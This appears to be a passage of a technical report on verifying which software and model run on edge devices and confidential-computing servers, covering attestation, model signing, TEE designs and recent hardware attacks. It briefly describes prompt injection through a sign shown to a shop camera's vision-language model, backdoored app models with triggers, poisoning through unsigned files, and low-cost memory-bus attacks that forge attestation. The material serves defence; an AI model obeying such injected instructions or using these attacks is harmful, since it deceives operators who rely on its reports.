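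Those times look optimistic. The same paper reports 5.3 seconds for a single chain of devices five layers deep, but a binary tree needs 17 layers to hold 100,000 devices. If 3 per cent of devices were also unreachable at random, a working device at the bottom of that tree would have only a 61 per cent chance (0.97¹⁶) that all 16 devices above it were reachable. The server would have to rearrange the tree or miss many healthy devices. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that when a combined tag fails, it is hard to tell which device caused the failure.

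The camera maker probably doesn't need collective attestation. On the laptop in the same study, verifying one ordinary signature took 0.07 milliseconds, so verifying 28 a second would take about 2 milliseconds of each second. The study used short keys, and a real verifier also has to handle connections and look up records, but that leaves plenty of time for the extra work. The cameras are also in separate shops and don't need to communicate with one another. Collective attestation makes more sense in a factory where thousands of sensors share a local network and a slow link to the outside.

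Operators also have to decide how often to check. Keylime's default interval is two seconds, which would mean 50,000 checks a second for the camera fleet. If each attestation took half a second, each camera would spend about a quarter of its time on attestation. Hsu and colleagues suggest an interval of 30 to 60 minutes instead, but acknowledge that earlier research offers no practical standard for choosing one.

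### Mixed hardware and shared records

A fleet that has grown over several years usually contains chips from several makers, each with its own format for evidence. The verifier needs separate code to read each format, and that code handles data an attacker may have written. In existing verifiers, a flaw in the code for one obscure chip can compromise the checks on every other device.

*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) moves this code out of the verifier. The evidence identifies a small program that can check it, and the verifier downloads the program and runs it in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with little access to anything else. Because a compromised device could name a program that approves everything, TrustMee records the program's hash and, where available, its signer in the verdict. The operator can then accept only verdicts from programs it has approved. To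 support a new chip, the operator approves a new program and doesn't have to rewrite the verifier.

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues demonstrated TrustMee on AMD SNP, Intel TDX and Intel SGX, which are trusted execution environments (TEEs) found mainly in servers. For AMD SNP, it added less than 3 milliseconds per check when the host accelerated the cryptography. A camera maker would still need someone to write the checking programs for its own chips. TrustMee also relies on the hardware's attestation being sound, so it doesn't protect against a stolen attestation key.

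Another project, TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), aims to standardise the record that these checks produce. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed the specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. The foundation took over the governance of TRACE in August 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). A TRACE record links the environment in which an AI agent ran, its software, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools it used. The format builds on RATS and other existing standards.

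Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* calls such a record a "tamper-proof receipt", which overstates the protection. A signature can reveal later changes to the record, but it can't ensure that the record was accurate or complete when the software wrote it. The Linux Foundation also reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads are weak evidence of how many organisations rely on TRACE. The specification is for AI agents and confidential workloads, mostly in clouds and corporate infrastructure, so it would suit a factory gateway that orders its own spare parts better than a shop camera.

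### Old measurements with new signatures

The camera that restarted at six and asked for credentials at nine sent measurements that were three hours old. The nonce showed that the signature was new, but not when the camera had taken the measurements. A camera that runs for a month without restarting could renew an hourly lease 720 times with the same start-up record.

Birkholz and colleagues show how a verifier can allow for this. It adds the duration of the exchange to the age of the measurement and compares the total with a limit:

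(time of verdict − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < limit

If the exchange takes two seconds and the camera started 20 days ago, the age appears to be two seconds based on the nonce alone, but the full age is 20 days and two seconds. With a limit of one day, the camera would have to restart before it could pass. The verifier has to trust the device to report correctly how long ago it started.

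The lease figures therefore hold only for changes that the next check can detect. An attacker who takes over a running program without changing anything the camera measures could keep renewing the lease until the camera restarts, and perhaps afterwards if they can break in again.

Between full attestations, each device in Hsu and colleagues' system checks its own TPM registers every two to five seconds and reports any change. This should catch software that the device measures as it loads. It won't catch an attack that leaves the registers unchanged, and malware in control of the device might suppress the report. Their claim to withstand attacks between check and use is also weaker than it sounds, because they count an attack as withstood if the next attestation detects it.

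Some systems also check how a program behaves while it runs. TrustMee can handle evidence of the path a program took through its own code, which may reveal that the program was hijacked even if its file is unchanged. This requires a specially prepared program and a verifier that has a map of the program's permitted paths.

Restarting more often is simpler. Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that restarts a device unless it keeps receiving recent results showing that it passed its checks. The timer also stops malware from blocking a restart indefinitely. A shop can spare a camera for two minutes at night, but automatically restarting a machine that controls a chemical process could be more dangerous than relying on an old measurement.

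### Approved software that misbehaves

Even a fresh measurement only identifies the software and cannot be used to tell whether it is secure. If the approved version contains a security flaw, every camera that runs it will pass the check until the operator withdraws the reference value.

Hash checks also miss attacks through a model's input, such as a misleading pattern in a camera's view. A vision-language model might follow written instructions in the image, so someone could hold up a sign telling the shop's camera to report an empty queue. This is known as prompt injection, and Microsoft advises organisations to assume it will happen.

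It proposes putting a mediator between the model and anything the model can affect. The mediator follows fixed rules and is not itself a model. It could allow the camera to call staff to a till but not to unlock a door, and limit the calls to ten an hour. Attestation can show that the mediator is the approved one. Permitted behaviour can still be wrong, for example if the camera calls nobody to a long queue. For serious or irreversible actions, Microsoft recommends independent approval or a physical safeguard.

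### Valid evidence from another machine

Research that drew press attention in July 2026 exposed a different weakness. Attested TLS adds evidence to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, so that a client can confirm that the server is a genuine TEE running approved software.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) formally analyzed seven ways to tie the evidence to a connection during the handshake, the exchange that sets the connection up. None of the seven prevented a relay attack, in which the client accepts valid evidence from one machine while connected to another. The attack can work even when the hardware and signatures are all genuine, because none of the methods guarantees that the evidence came from the machine receiving the client's data.

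The attack needs no physical access, but it does require an extracted short-lived TLS key. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-33697* describes the flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for running AI inside TEEs, as a relay attack that uses such a key. The flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. Sardar and colleagues also list Edgeless Systems' Contrast, software from Privasys and a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, as affected. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) adds Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

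Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found a similar problem in Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard (*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, 2026). Both were vulnerable to diversion attacks, which redirect a connection from the intended server to another machine.

Several of the affected developers accepted the relay finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI discussed the limits of its design and its plans to address them. The Consortium's project archived its code on 22 July, and the draft standard was withdrawn the next day. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July, rating the flaw's severity 7.4 out of 10. In September, Privasys moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake, the remedy Sardar and colleagues recommend. In their assessment that month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

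The September document lists 14 published advisories, but there are fewer separate flaws. Three entries describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, and one of the Edgeless entries concerns rules that fail to detect some substituted software. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the fault lies in one way of binding evidence to a connection, and that the hardware's root of trust remains sound. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the researchers' own remedy supports the argument, since it keeps the hardware and changes when attestation happens.

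In the protocols that Sardar and colleagues analysed, a server proves its state to a client. A camera has to prove its state to the operator's server, which their claims don't cover, but the camera maker still has to rule out the same kind of substitution. An altered camera that could pass off a clean camera's evidence as its own might collect the credentials meant for the clean one. For this reason, Birkholz and colleagues require a secure link between evidence and the environment it describes. Google also warns that a phone with only a basic verdict may be acting as a proxy.

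Microsoft recommends binding credentials to the approved software, which can limit the damage. If the credentials work only with a key inside the clean camera's protected hardware, they are of little use in the altered camera. This protection lasts only while the key stays secret, and the attack on Cocos AI depended on a leaked key.

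## Protecting and checking the model while it runs

A shop camera can pass remote attestation and still run the wrong model. The measurements taken at start-up usually don't include the model, because an app opens it later as a data file. An approved operating system will open whatever file the app requests.

Researchers have tried this on finished Android apps. In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe one team that altered the models inside 54 of 116 apps so that they misbehaved when a chosen trigger appeared. Another team left the models alone and changed the code that prepares images for them, which worked in 81.56 per cent of 320 apps. Both attacks compromised the integrity of the results and required modifying the app but not the operating system. Tsiatsikas and colleagues mention no response from the developers. An app check such as Apple's App Attest would probably catch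 a modified copy.

In *SoK*, a survey of AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide an on-device AI system into four layers: the input, the model file, the software that runs it, and the hardware that isolates it. They argue that protection has to cover every form the model takes on the device, including the stored file, any converted version and the copy in memory. They also distinguish secrecy from integrity, which are easy to confuse because the same hardware often serves both. Encrypting a model hides its parameters but doesn't by itself stop someone from substituting another model, while signing a model makes a substitution detectable but doesn't prevent copying. An operator that monitors a fleet mainly needs integrity, but much of the research has aimed at secrecy.

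### Signed files and build records

The check that needs the fewest resources is comparing the model's files with a signed list of hashes, as Scam Alert does when it loads its model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a common format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing, and reports that NVIDIA uses it to sign the models in its catalogue. On the servers that paper covers, however, enforcing the check at download is still a manual step. Running it by hand on 100,000 cameras would be impractical, so an edge operator should build the check into the app.

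Many developers sign files with Sigstore, a free service, so they don't have to guard a signing key for years. The developer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file, and Sigstore enters the signature in a public log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. The operator can still use the signature to detect tampering, wherever the file came from, but not to check whether a camera fetched its model from the approved server.

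A build record adds the file's history. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) says that under SLSA, a widely used framework for software supply chains, this record includes who built the file, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything that went into it. If a model malfunctions in the shops, the maker can use the record to find the build that produced it and any other models that share the fault.

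The signature has to cover more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines the common practice of signing only some files, usually the weights, while developers keep editing templates and configuration files. The attack it studied worked through the unsigned files. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents that attack. For the shop camera, the bundle should include the written instructions that tell the model what to count. A watch list of faces may change daily, so it would need its own signature.

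#### The file that was signed and the file that runs

The signature on a model may not cover the copy that runs on the device. Most edge models go through quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits in memory. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examine how this affects signatures. The provider signs the original weights, and then someone else, often a stranger, compresses them. Users run the compressed copy, which the original signature can't match. Whoever compressed the model can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who made it, not that it is faithful to the original. To verify that, someone has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

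Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two contained no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression with certainty, partly because GGUF has no fields for the compiler, processor and arithmetic settings that affect the result.

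Much of the problem behind the figure of 0 out of 198 is poor record-keeping, which is easy to fix. The source material was available for 148 of the collections. For four collections that disclosed their inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe. They then reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on a PC processor and five of eight on an Arm processor. A single compiler setting made the output identical on every platform they tested and worsened the model's text prediction by only 0.06 per cent.

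They also found that a statistical comparison could not replace an exact match. Harmless differences between builds could hide changes to about 0.2 per cent of the weights, and the comparison missed a carefully targeted edit. Repeating the compression does not help if the original weights are malicious, because compressing them correctly still produces a malicious model.

A camera maker that compresses its own models avoids most of these problems because it can sign the exact file it ships and keep the settings and calibration data an auditor would need to rebuild it. The problems matter more for a deployer that downloads an open-weight model someone else has compressed.

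A check at loading covers only the moment of loading, no matter who signs the file. An attacker who controls the operating system can skip the check, or wait until it has passed and then change the model in memory. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe two designs for small devices that reduce this risk. In one, the TEE signs statements about both the device and the model, and the verifier sees both. The other, IoTCloak, uses a processor feature to catch any attempt to write to the memory that holds the model. For a camera that counts customers, a signed bundle whose hash also appears in the attestation evidence is probably enough, because the most likely attacker has no interest in the count.

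### Why designers split models

Putting the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) should keep it out of reach of a compromised operating system. On phones and many boards, the usual TEE is Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for the operating system and apps and a secure world for a few trusted programs. Chip designers meant the secure world for small jobs such as storing keys, not for running something as large as a language model.

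Memory is the first difficulty, because TrustZone can protect only a few regions, typically eight, and each must be one unbroken block. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the secure memory available on a device at 10 to 32 MB, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 GB even after compression to 8 bits per parameter. Reserving 8 GB permanently would take half the memory of a 16 GB phone. Finding an unbroken block of that size on demand is slow. It took 6.44 seconds on the board tested in *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation.

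Losing access to the neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built to run models quickly, causes more delay. Device makers normally assign the NPU to the normal world, where other apps need it and its large driver program runs, so a model confined to the secure world has to use the general-purpose processor. Wu and colleagues measured 30.06 seconds of computation on that processor before the first word of an answer to a short prompt, compared with 1.94 seconds on the NPU.

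Designers therefore split the model, keeping a sensitive part in the TEE and sending the heavy arithmetic to the faster chip outside. Some designs leave whole layers (the successive stages of the model's computation) unprotected. *Amulet* (2025) observes that this directly exposes their contents, which may include much of what the model learned. Other designs disguise the weights before they leave the TEE and correct the results when they come back.

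Schemes for disguising models have a poor record. ArrowCloak (2025) was a response to an attack that had defeated five earlier schemes. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) then recovered working copies of models that ArrowCloak protected. The reconstructed classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54 per cent of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points.

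The attack broke ArrowCloak's guarantee that the weights would stay secret. The attacker needed the disguised weights, which a device owner can read, and the public model from which the private one was adapted, but did not need to send the private model any requests. ArrowCloak is a research design and has no vendor to issue a fix. Liu and colleagues tried a stronger version of the design, which cut agreement to 48.05 per cent in one test but required more work inside the TEE. A company that trains its model from scratch would not be vulnerable to this particular attack.

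Splitting the model protects its integrity even less well, because an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to alter the part outside the protected area. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) compared four earlier TrustZone designs in *VECODI*. They judged that all four protect the model from direct reading, but that none lets a verifier detect a forged result.

### Whole models in the secure world

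Two recent prototypes put the entire model inside TrustZone with much less overhead than the figures above suggest. A model uses its parameters in a fixed order, so *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts computing with the first parameters while it is still loading and decrypting the later ones. It also lets the two worlds share the NPU by moving only about 1,000 lines of driver code into the TEE, rather than the complete driver of some 60,000 lines. Compared with similarly optimised but unprotected inference, the first word arrived 5.2 to 28.3 per cent later on average, depending on the model and the task, and the rest of the answer came 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly.

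FlexServe avoids the search for an unbroken block of memory by adding a small hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls which memory the operating system can access. The operating system can still allocate protected memory and request it back, but can't read it. With this protection, generation was 3.01 per cent slower on average, and other applications kept 97.2 per cent of their normal performance.

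These results weaken the case for splitting models on capable devices, but they call for some caution because both systems come from the same institute in Shanghai, and both teams tested them on development boards rather than commercial phones. Both systems also change low-level software that normally only the device maker can install, so an app developer could not adopt either one without the device maker's help.

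FlexServe also signs each answer together with hashes of the request and the answer, so a distant server can confirm that the protected model produced that answer to that request. But if an ordinary app sends the request, a compromised operating system can change it before it reaches the model, or show the user a different answer afterwards. In a shop camera, it could supply yesterday's picture of an empty queue, and the signature on the resulting count would still be valid. Wu and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, which later research on TEEs addresses.

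### Protected virtual machines and AISeal

A protected virtual machine offers more room than the secure world. It runs its own small operating system, and a hypervisor keeps the phone's main operating system out of its memory. Wu and colleagues object that the second system uses extra memory and that the arrangement slows the phone even when no model is running. They infer this from the design without measuring a competing system. Wang and colleagues measured the extra memory-lookup step that this kind of isolation requires and found that it slowed ordinary benchmark applications by 2.0 per cent on average and 9.8 per cent at worst. The average slowdown seems tolerable for most operators.

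On 7 October 2026, Google introduced AISeal for Android, a protected virtual machine that several AI services can share. Ang and Jiang (2026) write in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* that AISeal is meant to keep personal data isolated even if an attacker takes over all of Android. It can hold an encrypted database of the user's messages, appointments and other context. Running foundation models inside it depends on "future integrations with AICore", the Android service for on-device models.

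Operators therefore can't yet use AISeal to find out which model produced an answer. It is also meant to protect the phone's owner more than the model's provider. Ang and Jiang say its controls are designed to let only the final answer out, which is good for privacy but will complicate logging.

Arm's successor to TrustZone, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), builds support for protected virtual machines, called realms, into the processor. Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *GuaranTEE*, ran a small image-recognition model in a simulated realm and counted 1.6 times as many instructions as outside it. They could not produce a full attestation report in the simulator. They expected devices with CCA in 2028. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) traces the extra work to the software that manages the realm. For one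 inference, the management layers executed about 63 million instructions, compared with 14.8 million for an ordinary virtual machine, while the model's own work hardly changed. Instruction counts from a simulator are a rough guide to speed, so the delay on a real device is still unknown.

### Spot checks during generation

AttestLLM keeps the model in the normal world, where it can use all the device's memory, and checks samples of the model from inside a TEE. Zhang and colleagues designed it for hardware vendors who worry that a reseller will replace the model on a device before the device reaches the customer.

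To prepare the model, the vendor slightly adjusts its parameters so that each layer carries a hidden signature, or watermark. The watermark appears in a layer's output when the layer processes secret test inputs. The vendor encrypts those inputs and the key for reading the watermark, and only the TEE can decrypt them.

While the model generates text, a timer in the TEE triggers a check every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The TEE picks a few layers at random, receives copies of them, runs the test inputs through them and reads the watermarks. If any bit is wrong, the TEE stops the model and resets the device. Between checks, a hypervisor monitors the memory pages that hold the model and blocks execution if they change. This is meant to stop anyone from presenting the approved model for inspection while running another.

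Because each check covers only some layers, a partial substitution can escape. Zhang and colleagues give the probability as

P(escape) = [C(L − t, k) ÷ C(L, k)]ʳ

where the model has L layers, the attacker has altered t of them, each check samples k, and r is the number of checks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that happen to contain no altered layer.

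In the paper's example, an attacker has changed four of a model's 36 layers. Each check samples four layers, so the attacker has a 61 per cent chance of escaping it. A 1,000-token answer is checked ten times, which reduces the chance of escaping every check to about 0.7 per cent. An attacker who replaces the whole model cannot escape even one check, because every sample contains an altered layer.

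Smaller changes are harder to detect. By the same formula, an attacker who alters a single layer has an 89 per cent chance of escaping one check and a 31 per cent chance of escaping ten. It would take 40 checks, or 4,000 tokens, to bring that below 1 per cent. The delay is worse when answers are short, because a camera that replies in ten tokens would give ten answers before the first check.

The formula also assumes that every altered layer fails the check, but a watermark can survive changes that a hash would detect. Zhang and colleagues watermarked a 16-layer model and then compressed it to 4 bits per parameter, which changes the stored values throughout the model. The watermark survived intact in 14 of the 16 layers. They add a second round of watermarking after compression to repair the other two. If a watermark can survive compression, it can presumably survive some deliberate edits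 too. In their tampering tests, however, they retrained four layers of a larger model on other data, and all four failed the check as intended.

On an eight-core Arm board, AttestLLM's checks added 9.3 per cent to the time per token for 4-bit models and 8.3 per cent for 8-bit ones, and about 7 per cent to energy use. Zhang and colleagues compare this with running the model piece by piece inside a TEE, which added 472.8 and 626.3 per cent to the time. That comparison overstates AttestLLM's advantage, because TZ-LLM and FlexServe run the whole model in protected memory and slow generation by less than AttestLLM does. The boards and models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but spot checks no longer clearly seem to have the lower overhead. Their remaining advantage is that the TEE needs only 512 MB of memory.

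The more serious limit is that Zhang and colleagues assume the operating system is trustworthy and rely on it to identify which memory holds the model. Their design therefore addresses a reseller who swaps the model without tampering with the operating system, and it needs remote attestation to confirm that the operating system can be trusted.

### Proof of execution on small devices

Proof of execution ties a particular result to a particular sensor reading, which none of the checks so far does. Kiri and colleagues point out that attestation certifies what software a device has installed but guarantees nothing about what the device then computes. Their system, VECODI, provides proof of execution on a microcontroller, a very small computer of the sort found in sensors and appliances.

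1. The model's provider installs the program and the model, and authorises a user for a set number of inferences.
2. The user sends a signed request with the next number in a sequence. The secure world rejects the request if the number has already been used or the allowance has run out.
3. The secure world closes off the program's memory, switches off interrupts (the signals that make a processor turn to other work) and starts the program. One uninterrupted run reads the sensor and passes the reading through the model.
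4. The secure world signs the identity of the program and the model, the sequence number, the settings and the result.
5. The verifier accepts the result only if the signature is valid and every item is the expected one. It never needs to see the image.

The allowance in the first two steps lets the provider limit how many requests a user can make, a control it lost when the model left the data centre. Someone who tries to copy the model by sending it thousands of queries will run out of permitted requests.

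VECODI also keeps the model-running code out of the secure world, where a bug could expose the device's keys. The code runs instead in ordinary memory that the secure world temporarily blocks everything else from accessing. This cuts the code that has to be trusted from 34,865 lines to 1,523.

Protection increased the time for an inference from 1,160.93 milliseconds to 1,161.76, a rise of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent. This excludes signing the proof, which takes another 230.38 milliseconds, about a fifth of the inference time. Kiri and colleagues reasonably argue that any design that authenticates its results has to sign them, but an operator starting from a device that doesn't sign its results would still notice the difference. Authorising a user takes 457 milliseconds and setting up the program takes 77, but neither has to happen for every request.

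The demonstration used a small image-recognition model. At 76 KB, it was roughly a hundred-thousandth of the size of an 8 GB language model, but still too big for the board's 64 KB of secure memory. Kiri and colleagues encrypted the last three layers and left the rest readable. Unlike the split designs described earlier, VECODI also checks the hash of the readable part, so an attacker can copy that part but can't change it without being detected.

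Switching off interrupts for more than a second is acceptable in a sensor that reports the temperature, but probably not in a controller that must stop a moving machine. Kiri and colleagues suggest a way to permit interrupts but have not implemented it. They also assume that the provider wrote the program correctly, and they exclude attacks that disturb the chip or measure its emissions. Within those limits, the proof would expose the reuse of yesterday's picture, because the approved program reads the camera directly, but not a photograph held in front of the lens.

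### Where defences are missing

Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers, of which ten are earlier surveys and 44 propose defences. Of the defences, 27 protect against theft of the model, which is 61 per cent rather than the half given in the review's abstract. Another ten protect private data, three address physical attacks and three address integrity. None of the 44 deals with deceptive inputs or with attacks that exhaust a device's battery or processor.

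The review's count of three integrity studies is probably too low, because it assigns each study to one main category. Its tables list model tampering among the threats that at least seven of the designs address. The gap in defences against deceptive inputs looks better supported. In a separate survey, Huang and colleagues sorted the defences into obfuscation, authorisation, TEEs and watermarking, none of which helps against a misleading image. There is general research on making models harder to fool, but researchers seldom include such methods in the protection they design for a device.

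Providers that spent millions on a model have had the most to lose, so they have focused more on preventing copying than on letting customers check that the right model is running. Huang and colleagues call existing defences partial, though they also say many published attacks rest on strong assumptions about how apps are deployed. An operator has to watch what the model does and reduce its power to act on a mistake, because a stronger TEE won't protect it from deceptive inputs.

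| Check | What it establishes | Reported cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed files, verified at loading | The files are the ones the signer approved | 0.06% worse text prediction for a compressed file that others can reproduce | Whether a compromised system skipped the check or changed the model in memory |
| Part of the model in a TEE | The operating system cannot directly read the protected part | Extra copying and correction between the TEE and the faster chip | Whether the exposed part reveals the rest; usually, whether the result is genuine |
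| Whole model in a TEE | The operating system cannot read or alter the model; FlexServe also signs answers | Generation 1.3–4.9% slower in TZ-LLM and 3.01% slower on average in FlexServe; first word 5.2–28.3% later in TZ-LLM | Whether the input was genuine; resistance to physical attack |
| Spot checks (AttestLLM) | The sampled layers carry the vendor's watermark | 8.3–9.3% more time per token; about 7% more energy | Changes to layers not yet sampled, or too slight to break the watermark; safety under a compromised operating system |
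| Proof of execution (VECODI) | The approved program read the sensor, ran the approved model and produced this result | 0.83 ms per inference, plus 230 ms to sign the proof | Whether the scene was staged or the answer is right; resistance to physical attack; use with large models |

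## How protected hardware has been broken and what operators can still rely on

Remote attestation, leases and proofs of execution depend on protected hardware to keep its keys secret and report its measurements correctly. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers showed that current Intel and AMD processors can fail at both.

Most of this research concerns servers. It mainly targets Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the trusted execution environments (TEEs) used for what cloud companies call confidential computing. TDX and SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. The cloud company controls the hypervisor but should not be able to read or alter a protected virtual machine. Each attestation report includes a measurement of the software the virtual machine started with.

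### Attestation keys from fully updated servers

*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack that took attestation keys from Intel servers with every security update and full trusted status. The researchers report that they could then sign false SGX and TDX evidence for software running without any protection. The attack broke the secrecy of the servers' memory, which also defeated attestation because the keys were in that memory.

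The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and think a hobbyist could do the same. They also attacked AMD's Zen 5 server processors and extracted a signing key from encryption software inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext hiding, a feature meant to stop earlier software attacks on encrypted memory, did not prevent this.

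The attack also affected AI services on NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing protects work on its graphics processors, and some services combine its attestation with Intel's. Chuang and colleagues could use false Intel evidence to present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The applications they attacked this way included a front end for a language model. Its users would have had valid evidence that protected hardware was handling their prompts when it was not.

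Chuang and colleagues broke the Secret blockchain network without using a stolen attestation key. All the network's validators, the computers that process its transactions, share one master key. The researchers obtained that key by attacking a single validator, which let them read the network's confidential data.

Neither AMD nor Intel offered a fix. AMD ruled one out in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel also indicated to the researchers that updating the processor's internal code could not change how current chips encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

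### False measurements from a genuine chip

TEE.fail read protected memory without changing it. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, also broke integrity, the guarantee that nobody outside a protected virtual machine can alter its contents. It affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX on machines with DDR5, the current generation of memory.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, trace the failure to a missing guarantee called freshness. The processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted but not that the memory holds the latest data. The chip makers had left this guarantee out to cover the large memories that servers need.

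The attacker must already control the server's software and needs one brief visit to install a small circuit board. The attacker can then do the rest through software. The parts cost $159 per system in batches of ten, excluding development and assembly labour.

On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues got a backdoored virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one. The genuine processor signed the false measurement, so they did not need to steal a key. They report forged attestation only on TDX, although DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

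Their results also weaken some earlier advice. Battering RAM, an attack from autumn 2025, used a device costing about 50 dollars and worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. In response, Intel (2025) pointed customers to an optional integrity mode on its newer server chips. That mode would stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but attackers could still forge the measurements of their own virtual machines. The mode is therefore more useful to customers protecting private data than to verifiers trying to detect impostors.

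De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD before publishing. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Both companies had already excluded physical attacks on memory from the protection these products promise.

### Two attacks that AMD agreed to fix

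Mior and Skyfall, made public in November 2026, need no equipment attached to the server's memory. Both require control of the hypervisor. Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, and an add-on device such as a graphics card. A malicious cloud company would have all of these. Neither attack depends on special hardware, so cost is a much smaller obstacle than access.

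*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, broke secrecy, integrity and attestation on SEV-SNP. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team gained access to a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless one. The team ran its tests on a single Zen 5 processor. It thinks the two previous generations may also be vulnerable but could not test them.

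In *SKYFALL*, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google broke only the secrecy that protected hardware provides. They recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected virtual machine. They had changed that machine's software to make the test easier, but they say a real attacker could succeed without the change. *SKYFALL* also reports leaks of the processor's internal code and of memory reserved for system management.

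AMD is fixing both flaws. It designed SEV-SNP to treat the hypervisor and the BIOS as untrusted, so the product should withstand an attacker who controls them. AMD dated its first fixes 12 August 2026. It planned to send server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, with fixes for embedded chips later. Customers then have to get the update from their server's manufacturer.

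Mior was also the third published attack in about a year to defeat SEV-SNP's protections during server startup. The first, RMPocalypse, appeared in October 2025. The second, Fabricked, followed in April 2026 and could also forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Mior exploits a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked does not address. After three successful attacks on the same phase, operators should probably expect more and plan for another urgent firmware update.

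### The dispute over physical attacks

The chip makers had ruled physical attacks out of scope well before these results appeared. Intel cites a 2021 publication, and AMD cites a table in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. Both say, in effect, that server TEEs rely on the data centre's owner to keep intruders away from the machines. Intel adds that anyone relying on a platform should understand how well it is physically protected.

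Researchers reply that many customers depend on the protection the vendors exclude. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that anyone can join from anywhere by presenting valid attestation. These networks use TEEs so they do not have to trust the machine's owner. De Meulemeester and colleagues object more broadly that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the servers. They also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by the police. KU Leuven (2025) notes that an attacker with physical access could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

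The vendors did disclose the limit, and a network that accepts hardware from strangers took a risk described in the technical documents. But the researchers have the better argument about ordinary customers, who would reasonably expect protection bought from a cloud provider to protect against the provider's own maintenance staff.

Whoever is right, the exclusion affects monitoring. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for Battering RAM or a related attack, so software that looks for known flaws by CVE number would not warn operators about them. Requiring the latest security update would not have stopped TEE.fail either, because the attack extracted keys from fully updated machines.

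Vendors sometimes fix physical attacks that they don't promise to resist. AMD fixed a flaw that required physical access, though it stated in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack was outside its promise, and it called the fix an extra layer of defence. An operator choosing hardware can therefore ask a vendor which physical attacks it has fixed, as well as which ones it promises to resist.

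### What carries over to edge devices

The server attacks are mostly a warning for phones, laptops and cameras, not a direct threat. De Meulemeester and colleagues say users of everyday laptops and phones don't need to worry about DDRop, and a shop camera is unlikely to contain SEV-SNP or TDX.

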